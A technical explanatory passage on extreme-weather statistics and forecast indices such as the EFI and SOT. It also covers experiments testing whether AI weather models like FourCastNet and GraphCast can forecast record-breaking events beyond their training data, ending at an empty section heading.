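In a stable climate, records become rarer as a series grows longer. After 60 years of measurements, the 61st year has a 1-in-61 chance of being the highest, because each of the 61 years is equally likely to hold the record. Warming makes recent years more likely to hold it, because the distribution has shifted upwards. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite evidence that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, and that rainfall records are also being broken more often. Unprecedented heat is emerging fastest in the tropics, where temperatures naturally vary so little that a small shift is enough to pass the old maximum.

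Statisticians call a distribution that changes over time non-stationary. They often let its location parameter μ depend on global mean temperature W, for example μ = μ₀ + μ₁W. A return period then applies only to a stated year or level of warming.

The effect of warming differs between rain and heat. Tsao and colleagues project that the most extreme rainfall will increase by about 7 percent for each degree of warming. If the location and scale parameters at the invented rain station both rise by 7 percent, and the shape parameter is 0.1, the return period of the 201.9-millimetre hour falls from about 5,100 years to about 3,200. This change is substantial, but small compared with the effect of uncertainty about the shape.

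In an invented temperature series, the year's highest temperature follows a distribution with a location of 34 °C, a scale of 2 °C and a shape of −0.25. Negative shapes are common for temperature. The 100-year hot day is 39.5 °C. If the distribution shifts up by 1.5 °C, that temperature has a return period of 16 years.

The same series shows the danger of trusting the upper bound that a negative shape parameter implies. Before the shift, that bound is 42 °C. If the true shape were −0.15, the bound would be 47.3 °C, and a few decades of data can easily leave an error of that size. A fitted upper bound is only an estimate, and actual temperatures may well exceed it.

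In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America brought the village of Lytton, British Columbia, to 49.6 °C. No place in Canada had recorded more than 45 °C before that heatwave. World Weather Attribution, an international group that studies how climate change affects individual weather events, fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to earlier yearly maximum temperatures for the region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, letting its location parameter rise with global temperature. Even with that adjustment, the 2021 value was above the distribution's upper bound, so the heatwave had a probability of zero under the fitted model.

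When the group added 2021 to the data, the fitted distribution no longer ruled out the event and gave it a return period of roughly 1,000 years, with a very wide margin of error. The group left open whether the region had been extremely unlucky or whether some process, such as dry soil amplifying the heat, had made such temperatures more likely than the earlier data suggested. A warning system that rejected forecasts above the earlier fitted bound as errors would have rejected a correct forecast.

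### Lengthening the record

If sixty years of records at one station are too few, nearby stations may provide more. The highest daily total at Zhengzhou's main station before 2021 was less than 190 millimetres, but Zhang, Shu and colleagues list 324.5 millimetres at Songshan in 1982 and 326.4 at Zhongmu in 2000, both within the city's administrative area. A planner who pooled these stations would have put the plausible maximum for the city much higher, though still far below what fell in 2021.

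In storm transposition, hydrologists move storms observed elsewhere in a region over the site of interest. They must judge which storms could have occurred there. As Tsao and colleagues point out, the method cannot supply combinations of duration, intensity and extent that the regional archive lacks.

Simulations can provide much more data than the observed record. Forecasting centres routinely re-run their current model from past dates to learn its errors, and a method called UNSEEN (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles) uses the archive of these runs. The runs for each date start from nearly the same weather, but after a few weeks they have diverged so far that each can be treated as a separate version of what that season could have been. The analyst discards the first weeks, pools the remaining data from all runs and years, and counts how often the model exceeds the observed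 record. In 2017, Met Office scientists used the method to estimate a 7 percent chance each winter that southeast England would have a month wetter than any on record.

*The extreme forecast index applied to seasonal forecasts* (Dutra, Diamantakis and colleagues, 2013) describes an archive of the kind that UNSEEN needs. ECMWF re-ran its seasonal model for every month from 1981 to 2010 with 15 members, which gives 450 versions of each season instead of 30. If these were independent, the standard error of the shape would fall to about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a shape of 0 from one of 0.1.

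However, the shape of the simulated distribution comes from the model. Before trusting it, analysts draw many short series from the simulations, each as long as the observed record, and check whether the observed mean, variability and asymmetry fall within the range of values across those series. They can rule out a model that fails this test, but passing shows only that the model resembles the ordinary part of the real distribution. They can't check the far tail because there are no observations there.

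The seasonal model in that archive also had grid cells of roughly 80 kilometres, too coarse to produce the merging storm cells that stalled over Zhengzhou. UNSEEN is therefore better suited to a wet month across a region or a heatwave across a country than to a single hour of rain over a city. The members also share the ocean conditions of the same thirty years, so they vary less than 450 independent seasons would.

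Machine-learning models can also generate storms, and the same caution applies. Tsao and colleagues trained one, StormGen, on ten years of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas. Its storms are slightly longer and wetter than real ones, which biases any rainfall frequency a planner computes from them. The researchers recommend treating generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

### The Extreme Forecast Index

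Return periods are useful for planning, but during an event a forecaster needs to know whether today's forecast is unusual for the place and time of year. A probability alone does not show this. ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index* gives the example of a 30 percent chance of more than 20 millimetres of rain in six hours in July, which would be unremarkable in New Delhi and extreme in Cairo.

ECMWF therefore compares each ensemble forecast with a model climate, the range of weather that its model produces for the same place, season and lead time. ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate* describes how this range is built from nine sets of re-forecasts spread over about five weeks of the calendar. Each set covers 20 past years with 11 members, which gives 1,980 values in total. Because the forecast and the climate come from the same model, a steady bias largely cancels out. A model that always produces too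 little rain can still show that a forecast amount is near the top of the model's range.

The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) condenses the comparison into one number between −1 and 1:

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp

Here F(p) is the share of ensemble members that lie below the p-quantile of the model climate. If the forecast matches the climate, half the members lie below the climate's median, 90 percent lie below its 90th percentile and so on. F(p) then equals p everywhere and the index is zero. If every member exceeds everything in the model climate, F(p) is zero throughout and the index is 1. The square root in the denominator gives more weight to the ends of the distribution.

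According to ECMWF, Extreme Forecast Index values from 0.5 to 0.8 usually mean that unusual weather is likely, and values above 0.8 usually mean that very unusual or extreme weather is likely. Dutra and colleagues used artificial data to relate the index to shifts in the forecast mean. When the forecast is as spread out as the climate, a shift of one standard deviation gives an index of 0.42, a shift of two gives 0.74, and a shift of 2.5 gives 0.85. With 50 ensemble members, sampling noise alone moves the index by about 0.08 in either direction.

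AI ensembles can also use the index if their developers first build a model climate from re-forecasts. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) did this for an ensemble of neural networks, with 12 members for each re-forecast. Messori and colleagues report that very large ensembles of this type reproduced ECMWF's index with similar reliability. Comparing a forecast with the model's own climate helps when an AI model makes strong storms too weak, but it fails if the model gives all strong storms about the same intensity.

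### Where the index stops

Tsonevsky (2018) of ECMWF notes in the training slides *Extreme Forecast Index (EFI)* that the index gives no further information about magnitude once it reaches 1. An ensemble member just above the highest value in the model climate counts the same as one at three times that value.

Since 2012 ECMWF has therefore published a second index, the Shift of Tails (SOT). *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) gives a formula for the upper tail that is equivalent to

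SOT = [Q_f(90) − Q_c(99)] / [Q_c(99) − Q_c(90)]

Q_f(90) is the 90th percentile of the forecast, and Q_c(90) and Q_c(99) are the 90th and 99th percentiles of the model climate. A positive index means that at least a tenth of the members lie beyond the climate's 99th percentile. The index has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as those members become more extreme.

To see how the two indices differ, suppose that in the model climate for daily rain, the 90th percentile is 20 millimetres, the 99th is 60 and the highest value is 120.

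| Ensemble forecast | EFI | SOT |
|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 60 mm | 0.87 | 0 |
| Every member exceeds 120 mm; 90th percentile 150 mm | 1 | 2.3 |
| Every member exceeds 120 mm; 90th percentile 400 mm | 1 | 8.5 |
| 15 percent of members predict 400 mm; the rest resemble the climate | 0.15 | 8.5 |
| 5 percent of members predict 400 mm; the rest resemble the climate | 0.05 | below 0 |

The EFI is already 0.87 for a 99th-percentile day and cannot exceed 1, so everything from there up to a storm without precedent has to fit in that narrow range. It also stays low when only a minority of ensemble members predict a catastrophe, and the SOT detects that case only if they make up at least a tenth of the ensemble. Finding a lone warning, such as the single regional run that predicted more than 400 millimetres of rain near Zhengzhou, requires looking at the individual forecasts.

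Neither index shows whether an event is unprecedented. The model exceeds its 99th percentile on one day in a hundred at that time of year, or about once every three years within a five-week season. A positive SOT therefore indicates a rare day, and a forecaster needs a much higher value, together with the actual record, before concluding that nothing like it has happened before. ECMWF's user guide suggests paying attention to SOT values above 0.5 for precipitation.

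Tsonevsky lists other limits. Two millimetres of rain in a desert can be extreme but harmless, and moderate rain on saturated ground can cause a flood without producing a high index. The model is also unlikely to capture the full threat from intense, very local storms. In dry places the 90th and 99th percentiles may both be zero, which leaves the SOT undefined. The indices can still help people decide when to act, and *The Value of Precipitation Forecasts to Anticipate Floods* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2025) converts them into triggers for early action.

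### When red is the highest colour

Colour-coded alerts reach their limit much sooner. Zhengzhou's alert was already red when forecasters expected 100 millimetres of rain in three hours, and it was still red when twice that amount fell in one hour. On 22 July the province's weather service also had a red alert out for four cities further north, where it expected more than 100 millimetres of rain, according to The Young Reporter. Red therefore covered both Zhengzhou's record hour and storms that a local official might reasonably have considered manageable.

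Zhang, Shu and colleagues count seven consecutive red alerts to the public when the rain was heaviest, and criticise their fixed format and lack of public impact. Someone who received the seventh alert could infer that the danger had continued, but not that it had grown. A colour above red would help until a storm exceeded that threshold too, and if forecasters used it often, people would come to treat it as they had treated red.

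Some newer products describe rarity directly. In *A new index to provide early alerts for extreme precipitation*, Keune, Barnard and colleagues present an ECMWF index that converts forecast rain into return periods. It then checks how large an area is affected and how long the rain persists. Before the floods in Valencia in October 2024, when more than 600 millimetres fell in a day, the index reached Level 3 at least three days ahead, early enough to position radar satellites to map the flood. But Level 3 is the highest of its three levels, so the final output saturates too. Publishing the underlying return period would remove this ceiling, but would expose users to all the uncertainty about the shape of the tail.

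Van Velthoven and colleagues use a measure that has no ceiling and needs no fitted curve. They call it record depth:

d = (x − r)/s

Here x is the new value, r is the old record for that place and calendar month, and s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maxima. A positive depth means the new value breaks the record. If the old record is 100 millimetres and the standard deviation is 18, an hourly rainfall of 201.9 millimetres has a depth of 5.7, whatever the shape of the tail. The measure gives no probability, and a short span of data makes r too low, but it can distinguish forecasts that a colour scale would show in the same colour.

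## Can a weather model trained without the strongest events forecast them?

Record depth and the other measures of rarity all start from a forecast, so they are of little use if an AI weather model cannot produce values beyond its training record. Waiting for record-breaking events is a slow way to test this. The results are also hard to interpret, because when a storm breaks a local record, the training data may still include many equally strong storms from other places. Some researchers have therefore deleted the strongest events from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on events of the kind they deleted.

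The method is older than today's AI weather models. In 2019 Scher and Messori tried it on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

With the usual constants, the point (x, y, z) keeps circling on a butterfly-shaped set called the attractor and never repeats its path. Messori and colleagues describe in their review a neural network that reproduced the attractor almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly on any part left out of its training data. The same equations hold everywhere on the attractor, so someone who knew their form could work out the constants from one part and predict the rest. The network learned only from examples, so nothing constrained its predictions for parts of the attractor it hadn't been trained on.

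### Removing the strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues applied this test to a real weather model. They call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but rarer and stronger than anything in the training data. They chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from Nvidia, because it takes much less compute to train than its successors. FourCastNet predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead and was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

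Cyclones with lower air pressure at their centres are stronger. Sun and colleagues removed every global snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, between 30°S and 30°N, which took out a quarter of the training data. In ERA5, pressures this low correspond roughly to storms of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale.

A model trained on a quarter less data might do worse at everything, so the researchers made a control training set by removing the same number of snapshots at random, matching the seasons and keeping every strong cyclone. Two other training sets each left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin.

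| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | deepen fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | a quarter, none with a strong tropical cyclone | about as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | a quarter, all with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | barely fall below 980 hPa, or weaken |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | about half as many | deepen in that basin, but less than with the full set |
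| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | about a tenth as many | deepen in that basin, but less than with the full set |

Results vary with the random numbers a network starts from, so the researchers trained five models on each training set, 25 in all. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors.

The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in the ERA5 reanalysis stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5 storms, but the label applies only within ERA5, which underestimates cyclone strength. More than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. For each storm, each of the five models made one forecast from each of 51 slightly different initial states, giving 255 forecasts per storm and 5,100 in total.

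The models trained on the full set did about as well as those trained after random removal, so having less data cannot explain the poor forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones. When these models started a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, they had some skill for the first day. Then the deepening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. That was about 8 hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in their training data, but the storms in the test went at least 18 hPa below it. When the models started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. Sun and colleagues describe this as a drift back towards the intensities in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to break down.

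In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour within a day. Almost all 255 forecasts from the fully trained models took its pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, then slowly strengthening, with its pressure still above 980 hPa after five days. The paper calls this predicted storm a moderate Category 3, while a later SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues places 980 hPa in the Category 2 range. Either way, the output looked like a plausible forecast of a weaker hurricane and gave no sign of error, and the agreement among the forecasts would have made it more convincing to a forecaster.

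The usual quality checks would not have shown that the models trained without strong cyclones were unable to forecast a major hurricane's strength. These models matched the others on global and tropical accuracy, the intensity of Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A weather service that chose models by these scores could have adopted one of them.

### Why low pressure elsewhere did not help

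The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa. Winter storms outside the tropics, called extratropical cyclones, often have pressures that low. If the network had needed only examples of low pressure, these storms should have been enough.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in physics between the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. An extratropical cyclone is driven by temperature contrasts between air masses, and its winds are distributed differently. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with weak winds. FourCastNet computes each step from all 20 variables across the globe, so a deep winter low gives it little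 information about how a hurricane develops.

Whether a novelty alarm detects such a storm also depends on which range of training data it uses. An alarm that compared central pressure with the global range would not have gone off for Hurricane Lee. One that used the tropical range would have gone off for forecasts that started after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa. In earlier forecasts, the initial pressure was within the tropical range, and the later predicted values were only slightly outside it.

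Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms from one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify, whether the forecast started early or late. For many of these storms, they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. They did about as well as the fully trained models on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. The transfer between basins surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned that such storms occur only in certain seas.

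FourCastNet could not extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to Category 5 storms, but it could partly transfer what it had learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another (translocation).

### Wind and pressure out of balance

Some researchers hope that AI models would handle unseen extremes better if they had to obey physical laws. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, the gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in tropical cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

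g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind circling the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the slope of the pressure surface, and the right side is the force needed to keep the air on its circular path. At 20° latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre, while a wind of 40 metres per second requires about 3.5.

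ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance at all distances from the centre, but FourCastNet's break it within about 200 kilometres, where the pressure field implies a wind that peaks too far out. The models trained on the full data were no more consistent than those trained without strong cyclones, so the broken balance is probably not the main reason for the failure, and enforcing it might not help. Checking for the imbalance would also be a poor way to identify bad forecasts, since it would have flagged the good ones too.

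Newer models do better on a related but easier test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the strongest wind with the lowest pressure in storms predicted by two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN. The rank correlations were −0.84 and −0.83, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis. Storms with lower pressure therefore tend to have stronger winds in these models, but the comparison does not test whether wind and pressure fit together at each distance from the centre.

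### The rain over Dubai

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres of rain in 24 hours at the city's airport, about a year and a half's worth, and 259.5 millimetres at the wettest station in the country. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a 100-by-100-kilometre box around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres in the AI models' training data.

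Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how three AI models forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres. Their three-day totals were about 10 and 15 percent too low. Both models gave useful forecasts eight days ahead, when GraphCast still predicted more than 40 millimetres. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 millimetres at five days. The comparison uses ERA5, which smooths out the local extremes that the gauges recorded. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

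The storm was unusual because of how wind and humidity combined. The southerly wind and the humidity were both high for Dubai but within the range of past values, yet together they produced a larger northward flow of moisture than on any day in the local training data. An alarm would have needed to track the product of the two variables to detect this.

Elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N, the training data included many extratropical cyclones with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. To find out whether GraphCast had relied on them, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in all such storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and continued the model's training on the altered data. The retrained model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just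 above 30 millimetres.

This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on rainfall in other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data still contained powerful storms, with their rainfall falsely capped at 30 millimetres. Those examples may have taught the model to predict too little rain, and a model trained without such storms might have predicted more. Testing this would have required training GraphCast from scratch without the storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

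Sun and colleagues also traced which parts of the globe influenced GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai six hours ahead. The forecast depended mostly on nearby conditions and faintly on the whole globe, while the AIFS forecast depended on a broad band of latitudes. Even the fastest jet-stream winds cover only about 2,150 kilometres in six hours, so much of this influence cannot represent moving air. They suggest the influence as one way a model could learn from distant storms during training, but caution that it does not prove the model does so. A simpler explanation for such learning is that the network uses many of the same weights everywhere, so training on a storm over Florida also changes its forecasts for Dubai.

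A model can still underpredict heavy storms when its training data contains stronger ones. The researchers picked the five wettest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, well below the 126 millimetres in the training data. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. This is partly because such storms are rare and partly because of spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns better than fine detail. Spectral bias affects rain forecasts because the heaviest rain falls over small areas. FuXi's developers had trained it on forecasts up to 13 days long, which encourages smoothing because fine detail is unpredictable at that range. Its one-day forecast for Dubai reached 44 millimetres, well above the local record of 33, so its weak five-day forecast was due more to smoothing than to the rarity of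 the event.

A model may therefore forecast reliably over a narrower range than its training data covers. A novelty signal triggered only when a forecast exceeded the global maximum would not have appeared for any of the five storms.

Translocation could be most useful in places with short records, such as much of Africa, as long as the training data include similar storms from elsewhere. Most AI models are trained on data that start in 1979, which leaves out Henan's great storm of August 1975, so any help with forecasts there would have had to come from later storms or from storms elsewhere.

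### The same storm in another climate

A warming climate also takes models beyond their training data, because it changes the conditions in which every storm develops. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, tested this with a February 2017 storm that contributed to the damage at Oroville Dam in California and the evacuation of more than 150,000 people. The storm was an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of air carrying large amounts of water vapour.

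The researchers took the state of the atmosphere on 5 February 2017 and changed its temperatures to represent two other climates, those of the late nineteenth century and the end of the twenty-first under high emissions. They based the temperature changes on 20 climate models and adjusted pressure and moisture to match. They then ran four AI models: GraphCast, FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and SFNO. A physics-based model had already simulated the same storm in the 2017 climate and the other two.

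The AI models simulated 5 to 6 percent more water vapour over the dam in today's climate than in the pre-industrial one, in agreement with the physics-based model. But overall they tended to respond less strongly to warming than the physics-based model did, especially in the much warmer future climate. Baño-Medina and colleagues take this weaker response as a sign of reduced skill at extrapolating.

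The reference is another model, since no one can observe the 2017 storm in the climate of 2090. The initial states may also have contributed to the weak response, because a neural network trained on data from 1979 to 2015 estimated some of the adjusted fields. Still, as in the cyclone experiment, the error is towards the conditions in the training data. If the error is real, forecasts of storms in a warmer climate will tend to be too mild.

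### Does the result hold for newer models?

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail to extrapolate too, mainly because current models all learn in essentially the same way, without physical equations. They also cite a comparison in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models. They write that "the burden of proof is on anyone who claims" that a model can extrapolate.

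The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. FourCastNet is an early, deterministic model, and the researchers had to add random noise to its inputs during training to keep its forecasts stable. A network trained on noisy inputs learns to pull them towards familiar states, which could strengthen the drift back to weaker storms. The fully trained models had the same noise and still predicted strong storms, so noise alone cannot explain the failure, but a model trained without it might drift less. The other models also had a large gap in their training data, with no examples of storms between Category 3 and Category 5, whereas many real records exceed the old one by a small margin.

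Sun and colleagues say that models might learn some other kinds of extremes from weaker examples. Heatwaves are a plausible candidate, because wind carries in part of the heat, as it also does on ordinary days. A hurricane, by contrast, strengthens through a feedback between wind, evaporation and condensation.

Evidence from 2026 is suggestive but not conclusive. Chalumeau and colleagues tested GenCast, FGN and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 178 tropical cyclones, without removing any storms from the training data. FGN located the storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90 percent of the 41 cases from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and the operational version of GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak. Their developers had trained them on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger, yet the predicted intensities stayed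 closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this pattern, which resembles the drift in FourCastNet, does not prove that the early training on ERA5 caused the weak intensities.

One 2026 test did withhold extreme events, and its result was more encouraging. Tsao and colleagues trained their rainfall generator, StormGen, without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and it still produced many storms beyond that limit. However, StormGen was given each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm, while a forecast model has to predict one from the weather alone. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) adjusted the initial state of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model turned it into a storm deeper than Hurricane Sandy. This shows that the model can produce such a storm,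 but not that it would forecast a real one correctly.

For probabilistic models, forecasts of real records support the same conclusion. Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute the claim that AI generally fails beyond past extremes, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the result its title states. But success on local records could come from translocation. In November 2026, Messori and colleagues still cited the FourCastNet experiment as the realistic version of the Lorenz test, and wrote that no published study had systematically tested generative or ensemble models on record-breaking events.

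Sun and colleagues have published the weights of all 25 models and the dates they removed from the training data, so developers can test a novelty signal directly by running the same Category 5 storm through a fully trained model and one trained without strong cyclones. If the signal responds to unfamiliar conditions rather than to any powerful storm, it should appear only with the second model.

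## Do AI forecasts do worse than physics-based ones when records are broken?

Removing storms from the training data shows what one model failed to learn, but forecasters also need to know how existing models perform when real records are broken. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reports a global test in which the physics-based models still did better. Two October 2026 studies of newer AI models, which forecast probabilities, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose and scored their cases.

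### The case for physics-based models

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each grid cell in each calendar month. They then searched for values over land in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time of day, so a single heatwave can produce thousands. Even so, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, so a model's average score over all weather hardly reflects how well it forecasts them.

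The test compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES. The main measure was the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares each error before averaging, so large errors count heavily. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

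The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near it. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the AI models lack physical equations and essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas HRES can compute a temperature that nobody has measured before. The three AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, possibly because they share training data.

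*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Erich Fischer, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the research, pointed out that the three AI models are from an older generation.

### Why a perfect average looks too low

Deterministic AI models tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes, because developers usually train them to minimize squared error or a similar measure. Suppose that, given all the available information, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The ideal single forecast is 38 °C, and over many such days its errors average to zero.

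About one in 44 of these days with a 38 °C forecast will still pass 40 °C. The average temperature on those days is 40.4 °C, so the forecast is 2.4 °C too low on average. It is 3.3 °C too low on days that pass 41 °C and 4.2 °C too low on days that pass 42 °C. The forecast looks too low because selecting days by their outcome excludes every day on which 38 °C was too high, not because it has a flaw that anyone could correct.

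The shortfall in this example grows by about 0.9 °C for every degree added to the threshold, which is almost the pattern that Zhang and colleagues read as a ceiling. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given state of knowledge, an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the gap. The same caution applies to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), in which Garg, Gergel and colleagues derive a bound under which all data-driven models underestimate records by an amount that grows linearly with the margin. They checked the bound on ten AI models during past heatwaves and cold spells, without a physics-based model for comparison.

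Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because anyone judged only on extreme days has a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who added 2 °C to every forecast in the example would have an RMSE of 0.5 °C on the days above 40 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the unadjusted mean. Over all days, the exaggerated forecasts would be worse, with an RMSE of 2.2 °C compared with 1.0 °C.

At longer range, the averaging visibly removes detail from the forecast maps. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six deterministic AI models 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the smallest temperature error over land as a whole. It switches to a separate network after day 10, and its forecasts lose much of their fine detail at that point. During six major heat events, its error was 30 percent larger than usual, and ECMWF's physics-based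 model predicted more of the extreme heat than any of the AI models.

The dilemma does not fully explain why HRES did better. A single run drawn at random from the distribution in the example would also average 38 °C on the days that pass 40 °C, and its RMSE on those days would be 2.6 °C, slightly worse than that of the mean. To do better on records, HRES must use information that the AI models miss, exaggerate extremes, or have an easier target.

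Zhang and colleagues ran further checks to address the objection. HRES again did better when they assessed precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, together with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. It also had smaller errors in cases selected because both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was also at a disadvantage in the main comparison, because the AI models started from ERA5 states that include observations from up to nine hours after the start time, while the states HRES started from include observations from only up to three hours after.

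Operational GraphCast underpredicted records in the 2020 test year, but according to Zhang and colleagues, its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. If so, the model had already trained on some of those records, and averaging is a more likely cause of the underprediction than an inability to extrapolate.

### Scores that count every day

The way out of the dilemma is to score all days, including those on which no record fell. The simplest such score is the Brier score, which needs only a probability p that the record will fall:

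Brier score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. In the example, the honest probability of passing 40 °C is 2.3 percent. A forecaster who always gives 10 percent scores 0.81 on record days, better than the honest forecaster's 0.95. But over all days the exaggerating forecaster averages 0.028, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.022. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected result by giving a probability they do not believe.

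The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole range of temperatures. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the temperature that occurs, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 when x is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees and equals the absolute error for a single-number forecast.

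The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same integral but starts it at a chosen threshold, such as the old record, so errors below that threshold don't count. Suppose the record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C. A forecast that gave no chance of passing 40 °C then scores 3 °C. If the day stays below 40 °C, that forecast scores zero, and one that gave some probability to a record gets a small penalty.

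Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found a way to apply such scores to deterministic models. For each model, they worked out which outcomes tended to follow a given forecast, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. For example, if 40 °C would be a record and fairly often follows forecasts of 37 °C, a 37 °C forecast is converted into an appreciable probability of a record. After every model was corrected this way, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for all the variables and lead times tested. GraphCast's forecasts therefore contained useful information about records, even where the raw forecasts were too mild.

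No forecaster could have used that information in quite this way, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same forecasts that they scored. Their result is the best possible in hindsight. A correction fitted to earlier years can only predict values that occurred in those years, so it always gives a new record zero probability.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), from the same group, found that HRES, the physics-based model, tended to exaggerate. False alarms accounted for 60 percent of its error score on heat records in 2022, 72 percent on cold and 79 percent on wind. The AI models forecast records less often, and most of their error came from records they missed.

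### AI ensembles and the records of 2022

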